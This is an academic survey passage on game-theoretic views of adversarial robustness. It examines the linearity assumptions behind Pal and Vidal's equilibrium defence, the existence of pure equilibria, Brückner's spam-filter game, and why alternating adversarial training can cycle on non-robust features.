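The first reason applies to networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces, and the bends where they meet have no volume (they form a set of measure zero), so a randomly drawn input will almost never land exactly on one. The second reason is that boundaries look nearly straight in plots of how a CIFAR-10 network labels the points around randomly chosen images. These plots are reproduced from earlier work by Warde-Farley and Goodfellow.

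### A set with no volume can be close to everything

The condition rules out inputs near a bend as well as inputs on one. A reviewer of Pal and Vidal's paper pointed out that the input space has thousands of dimensions and the bends have only two fewer. The reviewer saw no reason why the points within the attack budget's distance of a bend shouldn't fill a large part of that space. According to the reviewer, Pal and Vidal replied that this was an open research question. A second reviewer, who liked the paper more, also wanted a proof.

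In the plane, for example, a boundary is a line and its bends are points. Points spaced 2.8ε apart on a square grid have no area, but every location in the plane is within 2ε of one of them.

High dimensions can make the problem worse. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, note that as the dimension rises, the surface of a sphere concentrates ever closer to its equator, although the equator itself has no area. The same happens with sets that have two dimensions fewer than the space. Take a sphere of radius 1 and a flat set of this kind through its centre. In m dimensions, the share of the surface within a distance r of the set is

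1 − (1 − r²)^((m − 2)/2).

In three dimensions the set is a line, and 0.5% of the surface lies within 0.1 of it. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, and in 784 dimensions 98% of the surface lies within 0.1 of the set.

This refutes the measure-zero argument, but it doesn't prove that real data lie near bends. Burfitt and colleagues expect the places where several class boundaries meet to be negligible when the dimension is large and the distance is small enough. Measurements are needed to determine whether an attacker's budget is that small.

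### How much bending can the equilibrium tolerate?

The equilibrium doesn't need the score f to be exactly linear near each input. Suppose that within 2ε of each input x, the score differs from its linear approximation by at most η‖∇f(x)‖, so the approximation misplaces the boundary by at most about η. Let D be the input's distance from the linearised boundary after the defender's shift, with D negative if the shift has pushed the input across.

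No attack can change the label if D is at least ε + η, and FGM already changes it if D is below ε − η. Another attack can therefore do better than FGM only on inputs with D between these two values, so the attacker's gain from switching is at most the share of the data in that range.

In the earlier example with five inputs on a line, a budget of 0.5 and a shift of 0.3, the equilibrium holds for any error up to η = 0.1. The four protected inputs are at least 0.6 from the boundary after the shift, and the fifth is already on the wrong side. The defender can't do better with another shift, because an error of 0.1 is too small for one shift to protect both −0.2 and 0.3.

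So the result can still hold for a trained network whose score is slightly nonlinear. Whether it does depends on how far the score departs from a straight line over a distance of 2ε, especially in the directions an attacker would choose.

### How straight are real boundaries?

ReLU networks are exactly linear only over tiny distances. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) measured how far each MNIST test image was from the edge of the region where the network is linear. In an ordinary network with 98% accuracy, the median distance was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091. No two of the 10,000 test images shared a region. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) also reports small regions in normally trained networks.

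Pal and Vidal cite Lee and colleagues because their training method makes networks more linear. The method raised the median distance to 0.0092 at the same accuracy, and to 0.030 with accuracy one percentage point lower. The perturbations that fool MNIST networks are much longer, around 1 or 2, so an attack crosses many edges. That need not matter much, since each edge may change the slope only slightly, and an edge far from the boundary doesn't bend the boundary at all.

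*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, because it measures the curvature of the boundary itself. The measurements used networks with smooth units, since curvature isn't defined at a sharp corner. On CIFAR-10, the boundary curved more along directions in which it was close to the image than along random directions. The plots that Pal and Vidal reproduce have the FGM direction on one axis and a random direction on the other, and they extend only ε from the image instead of 2ε, so they are likely to make the boundary look flatter than an attacker would find it.

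Paiton and colleagues also searched for the nearest boundary point in one direction after another, with each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Their results can be used to check whether the boundaries are flat. If a boundary is flat, a perturbation at right angles to the shortest path runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. With ten labels, an image has at most nine such boundaries, one for each wrong label. If all nine were flat, the search would find boundary points in at most nine directions.

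The following shares come from their accuracy figures. They count only images that the network labels correctly without an attack.

| Network | Length of perturbation | Fooled in the first direction | Fooled in the tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.25 | 98% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.25 | 12% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 1 | 60% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 2 | 97% | 81% |
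| MNIST, ordinary | 2 | 98% | 5% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 4 | 100% | 67% |

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the assumption appears to fail badly. With a budget of 0.125, so that 2ε is 0.25, 89% of images have a boundary within reach that nine flat pieces can't account for. The check is inexact because the search is numerical and must keep pixel values within their limits, so it may find in a later direction part of what it missed in an earlier one. But such small errors are unlikely to explain so large a share.

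The assumption holds much better on MNIST at a length of 2, and on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at short lengths. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary directly and also found that adversarial training flattens it, most of all near the images. In the last CIFAR-10 row, where the perturbations are long enough to fool nearly every image, the flatness has largely gone.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) separately measures how far one can move from an image before the last hidden layer of a fully connected MNIST network departs noticeably from its linear approximation. In the trained network, this distance was about three times shorter along the most sensitive directions than along the least sensitive ones. Training roughly doubled the distance even along the sensitive directions, so the trained network was more linear than a random one, but it was least linear in the directions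 an attacker would choose.

Training against the equilibrium attack can create curvature. Researchers sometimes save computation by training on single-step attacks such as FGSM, and the network may then suddenly lose its robustness to attacks with several steps. *SORA* (2026) explains that in such a network the loss rises and then falls along the gradient, which requires strong curvature in that direction. A full-length step overshoots the worst point, so the single-step attack is no longer a best response to the network trained against it.

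### The experiments on digits and clothing

Pal and Vidal tested their equilibrium on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing. For each of the 45 pairs of classes in each collection, they trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell the two apart. They compared FGM with PGD, which here takes ten FGM steps and rescales the total perturbation to length ε after each one. They don't state the value of ε.

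The averages over all pairs are based on the linearised score, not the network's real output. The paper gives real accuracies for one pair, the digits 0 and 1. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Defence | MNIST pairs, linearised | Fashion-MNIST pairs, linearised | 0 and 1, linearised | 0 and 1, real network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| FGM | None | 53.3 | 47.4 | 48.3 | 63.0 |
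| FGM | Constant shift | 71.2 | 67.4 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| PGD | None | 71.9 | 74.7 | 85.6 | 47.7 |
| PGD | Constant shift | 94.0 | 90.3 | 99.1 | 75.1 |

In the linearised columns, FGM does more damage than PGD with or without the shift, as the theorem requires. This barely tests the assumption, because FGM is by construction the best attack on a linear score, while PGD follows the gradients of the real network and is then evaluated on the linearised one.

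On the real network, PGD is instead the stronger attack. Switching from FGM to PGD lowers accuracy by 15.3 percentage points when there is no defence and by 20.5 points when there is a shift. FGM is therefore not a best response in either case, so FGM and the computed shift are not an equilibrium for this network. PGD succeeds where FGM fails on at least a fifth of the shifted images, and on each of those the linear approximation must be wrong by enough to affect whether an attack succeeds.

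The shift still raises real accuracy by 32.6 points against FGM and by 27.4 points against PGD. The PGD figure probably overstates the defence's benefit, because Pal and Vidal computed the PGD perturbations on the original images, without taking the shift into account. Ignoring the shift doesn't weaken the attack when the score is linear, but on a nonlinear network the gradient changes after the shift. An attacker who knows the shift v could instead run PGD on f(x + v), the classifier that results from adding v to every input.

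The digits 0 and 1 are also an unusually easy pair to defend. Under FGM, the linearised accuracy with the shift is 94.5% for this pair and averages 71.2% over all pairs. A shift can push correctly classified inputs over the boundary, but the tables don't show how it affects accuracy without an attack.

The gap between real and linearised accuracy reaches 37.9 points for PGD without a defence. One reviewer thought the gap made the game's payoff hard to interpret, and maintained their recommendation to reject the paper.

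### Finding the shift from a sample

A real defender doesn't know the whole distribution of inputs and can compute only c_n(v), the share of n sample inputs that a shift v protects. Let sᵢ(v) be the left side minus the right side of the robust-set inequality for input xᵢ, so that v protects xᵢ when sᵢ(v) is zero or more. Gradient methods can't maximize the number of protected inputs directly, because that number is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero or undefined. Pal and Vidal therefore replace each input's contribution with a ramp that is 0 when sᵢ(v) is negative, equals sᵢ(v) between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 above that. They then take gradient steps to increase the sum, shortening v whenever it grows longer than ε.

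Maximizing the sum of the ramps can give a shift that doesn't protect the most inputs. In the five-input example, where f(x) = x, the sum is highest at a shift of 0.5, which protects three inputs, although a shift of 0.3 protects four. Multiplying the score by ten leaves every label unchanged but makes the ramps steeper, and their sum is then highest at 0.3. The result also depends on the starting point, because the ramp is flat for unprotected inputs and they contribute nothing to the gradient with respect to v. In this example, gradient steps that start from no shift never move, with either version of the score.

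Suppose, however, that the defender does find the shift with the highest sample coverage, vₙ. Its true coverage may fall short of the best possible because the sample underrates v*, overrates vₙ, or both. The shortfall is therefore at most twice the largest sampling error:

c(v*) − c(vₙ) ≤ 2 sup_v |c_n(v) − c(v)|.

The size of this error depends on how many different groups of sample inputs the shifts can protect. Each input makes one flat cut through the ball of permitted shifts, and all shifts in the same region between cuts protect the same inputs. In a plane, n lines make at most (n² + n + 2)/2 regions. In m dimensions, the number grows like nᵐ. A standard result from learning theory then bounds the average error:

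E[sup_v |c_n(v) − c(v)|] ≤ 4√(m log n / n).

For a fixed m, the bound shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so Pal and Vidal conclude that a finite sample is enough to learn the defence. But m is large for images. Each MNIST image has 784 pixels, and about 12,700 of the training images show the digits 0 or 1. With these values, the square root is 0.76, the bound on the average error is 3.1, and the bound on the shortfall is 6.1. Coverage lies between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can never exceed 1, and the bound is uninformative at this sample size. The whole MNIST training set has 60,000 images, but reducing the bound on the shortfall below 1 would take about 670,000, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 400 million.

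The count of regions is what makes the bound weak. An unlucky sample is improbable, since with 12,700 images the largest sampling error has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of exceeding its average by more than 0.02. The count allows for gradients that span all 784 dimensions. If the gradients at all the images lay in a ten-dimensional space, m would be 10 and the bound on the shortfall would be 0.69, which is still weak but no longer vacuous. Pal and Vidal report that coverage converged faster in their experiments than the bound requires, and they expect that newer methods from learning theory could tighten it.

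## Can alternating training reach a pure equilibrium that exists?

Pal and Vidal's defender doesn't change the trained network, but in adversarial training the defender retrains it on attacked inputs. If the attacker and defender take turns making full best responses and their strategies stop changing, they have reached a pure equilibrium. But their strategies may never stop changing, even if the game has a pure equilibrium.

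### When must a pure equilibrium exist?

The Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives the standard conditions for a pure equilibrium. *On the existence of pure-strategy perfect equilibrium in discontinuous games* traces the result to papers from 1952. In the version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3*, a game has a pure equilibrium if it meets three conditions:

- Each player's strategies form a non-empty, compact and convex set in a space with finitely many dimensions. Compact here means that the set is bounded and includes its own edges.
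- Each player's payoff is continuous, so a small enough change in anyone's strategy changes it only slightly.
- Each player's payoff is quasiconcave in that player's own strategy, so the average of two strategies never pays less than the worse of the two.

The error count over arbitrary classifiers meets none of these conditions. No finite list of numbers can describe every classifier. The set of labellings isn't convex, because the midpoint between +1 and −1 is not a label. The payoff isn't continuous, because an input that crosses the boundary changes from correct to wrong all at once.

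Neither player's payoff is quasiconcave. Suppose one classifier gives two positive inputs scores of 1 and −3, and another gives them −3 and 1. Each classifier errs on one input, but their average scores both inputs −1 and errs on both. For the attacker, the earlier classifier that outputs +1 only between −0.4 and 0.4 provides an example. Moving a positive input from 0 to −0.5 or to 0.5 causes an error, but the average of these two moves leaves the input at 0, where it is classified correctly.

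Glicksberg (1952) showed that a mixed equilibrium exists when payoffs are continuous and strategy sets are compact. The error count isn't continuous, so Meunier and colleagues needed a different argument to prove their theorem. All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Pydi and Jog's pure equilibrium exists without them.

### Spam filters with smooth costs

The simultaneous-move spam game of Brückner and colleagues does meet the conditions. The filter's designer chooses the weights w of a linear classifier, and the senders change each email from xᵢ to zᵢ. Spam has the label +1. In the version based on logistic regression, with n equally important emails, each player minimises a cost:

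designer: (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·zᵢ)) + (ρ_D/2)‖w‖²

senders: (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(w·zᵢ)) + (ρ_S/2n) Σ ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The designer wants correct labels and small weights. The senders want every email to get through with as little change as possible. Both loss functions are smooth and convex in the player's own choice, and Brückner and colleagues restrict both choices to bounded convex sets, so a pure equilibrium exists.

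They also prove when it is unique, replacing a 2009 theorem whose proof Kanzow had found to be flawed. Uniqueness needs three further conditions:

- The two players' loss functions have the same curvature at every score.
- The weights on the two regularisation terms, ρ_D and ρ_S, are large enough in combination. In the version above, ρ_D × ρ_S ≥ 1 suffices.
- Either both players attach the same importance to each email, or the cost of changing one email doesn't depend on how the senders change the others.

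The proof uses a result from *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965). Let the vector u contain both players' choices, and let G(u) contain the gradient of each player's cost with respect to that player's own choice, with suitable positive weights. If u and v are both equilibria, no player can lower their cost by moving from one towards the other, so G(u)·(v − u) ≥ 0 and G(v)·(u − v) ≥ 0. Adding these gives (G(u) − G(v))·(u − v) ≤ 0. The three conditions make this product positive for any two different points, so there can't be two equilibria.

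Like Pinot and colleagues' attacker, the senders incur a penalty for changing inputs, yet this game has a pure equilibrium. The smooth loss explains the difference. Unless the bound on their choices gets in the way, the senders' best response satisfies

zᵢ = xᵢ − s(w·zᵢ) w / ρ_S,

where s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Every email moves at least a little, including emails that already get through, and a small change in w changes these moves only slightly. The senders never empty a band next to the boundary, so the relabelling argument has nothing to work on.

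The game also isn't zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the senders' loss for a spam email with score t would be −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is not convex. Brückner and colleagues use log(1 + eᵗ) instead, which also falls as the score falls but is convex.

### Two procedures that converge, and the spam results

Brückner and colleagues give two algorithms that provably reach the unique equilibrium. The first computes both players' best responses but moves only part of the way towards them, choosing a step that reduces the players' total possible gain from switching. The second follows gradients, with an extra look-ahead step.

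In experiments on samples of 400 emails, both algorithms started from random points. When the condition on ρ_D and ρ_S held, every run reached the same equilibrium to within numerical accuracy. The runs still agreed when the product of ρ_D and ρ_S was as little as a quarter of what the condition requires. When the product was smaller than that, some runs did not converge or moved toward different equilibria.

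They then compared the equilibrium filter with ordinary logistic regression on four email collections, averaging the results of 100 repetitions. The scores below are F-measures, which combine the share of spam caught with the share of blocked emails that are spam.

| Collection | Unaltered emails, ordinary filter | Unaltered emails, equilibrium filter | Altered emails, ordinary filter | Altered emails, equilibrium filter |
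|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The equilibrium filter performs slightly worse on unaltered emails and better on altered ones. This test favours it, because the simulated senders play the equilibrium strategy that the filter was designed to counter. A fairer test used real emails that arrived after the training data. In 80 comparisons, the equilibrium filter was significantly better than logistic regression 59 times and significantly worse 5 times. Training the equilibrium filters took up to 150 times as long as training their ordinary counterparts.

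### Features the attacker can overturn

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a zero-sum game that is closer to adversarial training on images. The defender chooses the weights w of a linear classifier with score w·x. The attacker can change each feature of x by up to ε without penalty.

Feature i has mean μᵢ among positive inputs and −μᵢ among negative ones, and the features are independent given the label. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, which means the attacker can cancel or reverse its average signal, and robust otherwise.

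The attacker maximises, and the defender minimises,

E[max(0, 1 − Y w·(X + δ(X, Y)))] + (γ/2)‖w‖².

Here δ(X, Y) is the perturbation. The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero when the score is on the correct side by at least 1 and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The second term discourages large weights. (Balcan and colleagues write λ for γ, but λ already stands for the attacker's penalty here.)

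Balcan and colleagues note that theorems for convex-concave games don't apply, because the attacker maximises a loss that is convex in the perturbation. For a finite sample of distinct inputs, the Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem still gives a pure equilibrium if one treats the attacker as a separate player for each input, as Brückner and colleagues do in their uniqueness proof. Each of these players maximises a loss that is quasiconcave, because it only rises as the score moves the wrong way. The defender's weights effectively lie in a bounded set, because very large weights give the defender a worse objective value than zero weights. This argument doesn't show what the equilibrium looks like, but Balcan and colleagues construct one.

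### The equilibrium ignores non-robust features

In the constructed equilibrium, the attacker moves every robust feature by the full ε towards the opposite class and moves the mean of each non-robust feature to exactly zero.

The defender's best response gives the non-robust features no weight. After the attack, each of these features averages zero in both classes and is independent of the others, so it only adds noise to the score. With a convex loss, noise can't lower the average loss, and any weight on these features increases the second term. The attack doesn't change the sign of a robust feature's mean, so the feature's weight is zero or more when its original mean is positive.

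The attacker also can't gain by switching, because moving a robust feature further would exceed the budget, and moving a feature with zero weight doesn't change the score.

Every pure equilibrium of this game has the same classifier. Suppose two equilibria had classifiers u and v. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so u and v would both be best responses to the same attack. The term (γ/2)‖w‖² makes the best response to each attack unique, so u and v are equal. The attack need not be unique, because some inputs may have zero loss whatever the attacker does.

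Bose and colleagues' equilibrium result for logistic regression excluded weights of zero. Zero weights need separate treatment, as Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium for a different loss shows. In that equilibrium, the attacker must perturb features with zero weight by less than the full budget.

### The cycle

Alternating best responses can fail to reach this equilibrium because the attacker uses the full budget against any feature with a nonzero weight. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.3 among positive inputs and the budget is 0.5. If its weight is positive, the attack moves the mean to −0.2. Retraining then makes the weight negative, because the feature is now negatively correlated with the positive class. The next attack starts from the original inputs and moves the mean to 0.8, so retraining makes the weight positive again.

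Suppose this is the only feature, it equals exactly 0.3 for positive inputs and −0.3 for negative ones, and γ is 1. The best weight then equals the feature's mean over positive inputs in the training data.

| Round | Weight before the attack | Positive mean after the attack | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

From then on, the weight alternates between −0.2 and 0.8. Each new classifier misclassifies every input under the next attack, and the one with weight −0.2 also misclassifies every unaltered input. At equilibrium, the attacker moves the mean only to 0 and the weight is 0, so a useful classifier would need other, robust features.

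Alternating training moves away from the equilibrium classifier even if it starts there. When the feature's weight is 0, every attack does equally well, and the standard attack formula leaves the feature unchanged. Its mean stays at 0.3, so retraining gives the feature a weight of 0.3 and the cycle begins.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on a non-robust feature never stays positive or stays negative for two rounds in a row. Each round therefore changes the weight by at least its current size, so the classifier can converge only if the weights on all non-robust features shrink to zero.

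They then describe data for which the weights don't shrink. One robust feature matches the label with probability p, and many weak features each have a small positive mean of less than half the budget. An attack that uses the full budget to reverse a weak feature leaves it with a stronger average signal than before, so a classifier retrained on the attacked inputs benefits from using it. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough weak features and large enough γ, training does not converge.

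### Does a penalty remove this equilibrium?

The equilibrium attack moves features that have no weight, which gains the attacker nothing. The bell-curve equilibrium also depended on unnecessary moves, and even a tiny penalty removes it. With the hinge loss, a penalty can shift the equilibrium instead of removing it.

If the one-feature example includes a norm penalty with coefficient λ = 0.1 and the feature's weight is also 0.1, each unit of movement towards the opposite class raises both the loss and the attacker's penalty by 0.1. The attacker is therefore indifferent between all such moves within the budget and can move the mean from 0.3 to 0.1. The defender's best response to a mean of 0.1 is a weight of 0.1, so this is a pure equilibrium. For any λ below 0.3, the equilibrium weight is λ, so it approaches 0 as the penalty does.

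### Training on the worst-case loss

As a remedy, Balcan and colleagues study what they call optimal adversarial training. For a linear classifier, the worst attack is FGSM, which moves the score by ε‖w‖₁ towards the wrong side. The defender can substitute this into the loss before minimising it:

E[max(0, 1 − Y w·X + ε‖w‖₁)] + (γ/2)‖w‖².

In the example, a positive weight w on the feature raises the average score on the correct side by 0.3w, but the attack term subtracts 0.5w, so the defender's best choice is a weight of zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that the same holds for every non-robust feature in their game, extending an earlier result for Gaussian features.

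The minimiser is also the equilibrium classifier. Because a pure equilibrium exists, its classifier has the lowest possible worst-case loss, and the term with γ ensures that only one classifier does. The defender can therefore find this classifier without computing the equilibrium attack.

The cycle depends on the defender retraining fully before the attacker responds. If the defender instead takes one gradient step after each attack, that step is also a step of optimal adversarial training, because the two losses have the same gradient at the weights the attacker has just attacked. The combined loss is convex, so these steps converge if their size shrinks at a suitable rate. Standard adversarial training recomputes the attack at every step, so it is closer to this procedure than to alternating best responses.

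It also helps if the defender retrains each time on all the attacks so far. In the one-feature example, the weight then equals the average of the means those attacks produced. When that average is positive, the next attack moves the mean to −0.2, and when it is negative, the next attack moves the mean to 0.8, so the average tends to zero. In the long run, about four attacks in five move the mean to −0.2.

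### Experiments with linear classifiers

Balcan and colleagues first compared the two methods on artificial data with 2,000 features, using 10,000 inputs for training and 1,000 for testing. The robust feature matched the label 70% of the time. The other features had a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and the attacker's budget was 0.02.

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Accuracy under attack |
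|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 100% | 0% |
| Optimal adversarial training | 70% | 70% |

The weights kept fluctuating under alternating training and were more stable under the other method. The weak features explain the first row because their sum averages about 20 for positive inputs, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, and so identifies the label almost perfectly. But the attacker can move that sum by 40, which reverses its sign. The second row matches the 70% reliability of the robust feature, so robustness here lowers ordinary accuracy by 30 points.

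The non-convergence theorem does not cover these settings, because its condition on p fails for every γ. This suggests that cycling is more common than the theorem guarantees.

The second experiment trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, with 8,000 training images and 1,500 test images. Training ran for 50 rounds of five gradient steps each. With a budget of 64/255 per pixel, optimal adversarial training reached about 80% accuracy under attack by round 10, compared with 20% for alternating training. The weights changed almost three times as much from round to round under alternating training. At a budget of 96/255, the accuracies under attack were about 50% and 0%, respectively. Both methods fell to 0% at 128/255, which is large enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey.

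The results for different numbers of gradient steps per round fit the one-step argument. With one step, alternating training and optimal adversarial training were about equally robust, which Balcan and colleagues found surprising. Compared with one step, two steps lowered the accuracy of alternating training under attack by 10%, and three lowered it by almost 20%. More steps slightly improved optimal adversarial training. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the experiment also shows that the problem can occur when the assumptions of the proofs do not hold.

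There is no exact formula for the worst attack on a neural network, and Balcan and colleagues leave that case to future work. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) criticises existing equilibrium analyses of adversarial training for relying on toy models, but finds a related problem in practice called robust overfitting, where a network's accuracy on new images under attack can decline late in training. The paper attributes this decline to non-robust features that the network memorises after the learning rate drops, and compares it with how Balcan and colleagues' linear classifier keeps fitting such features.
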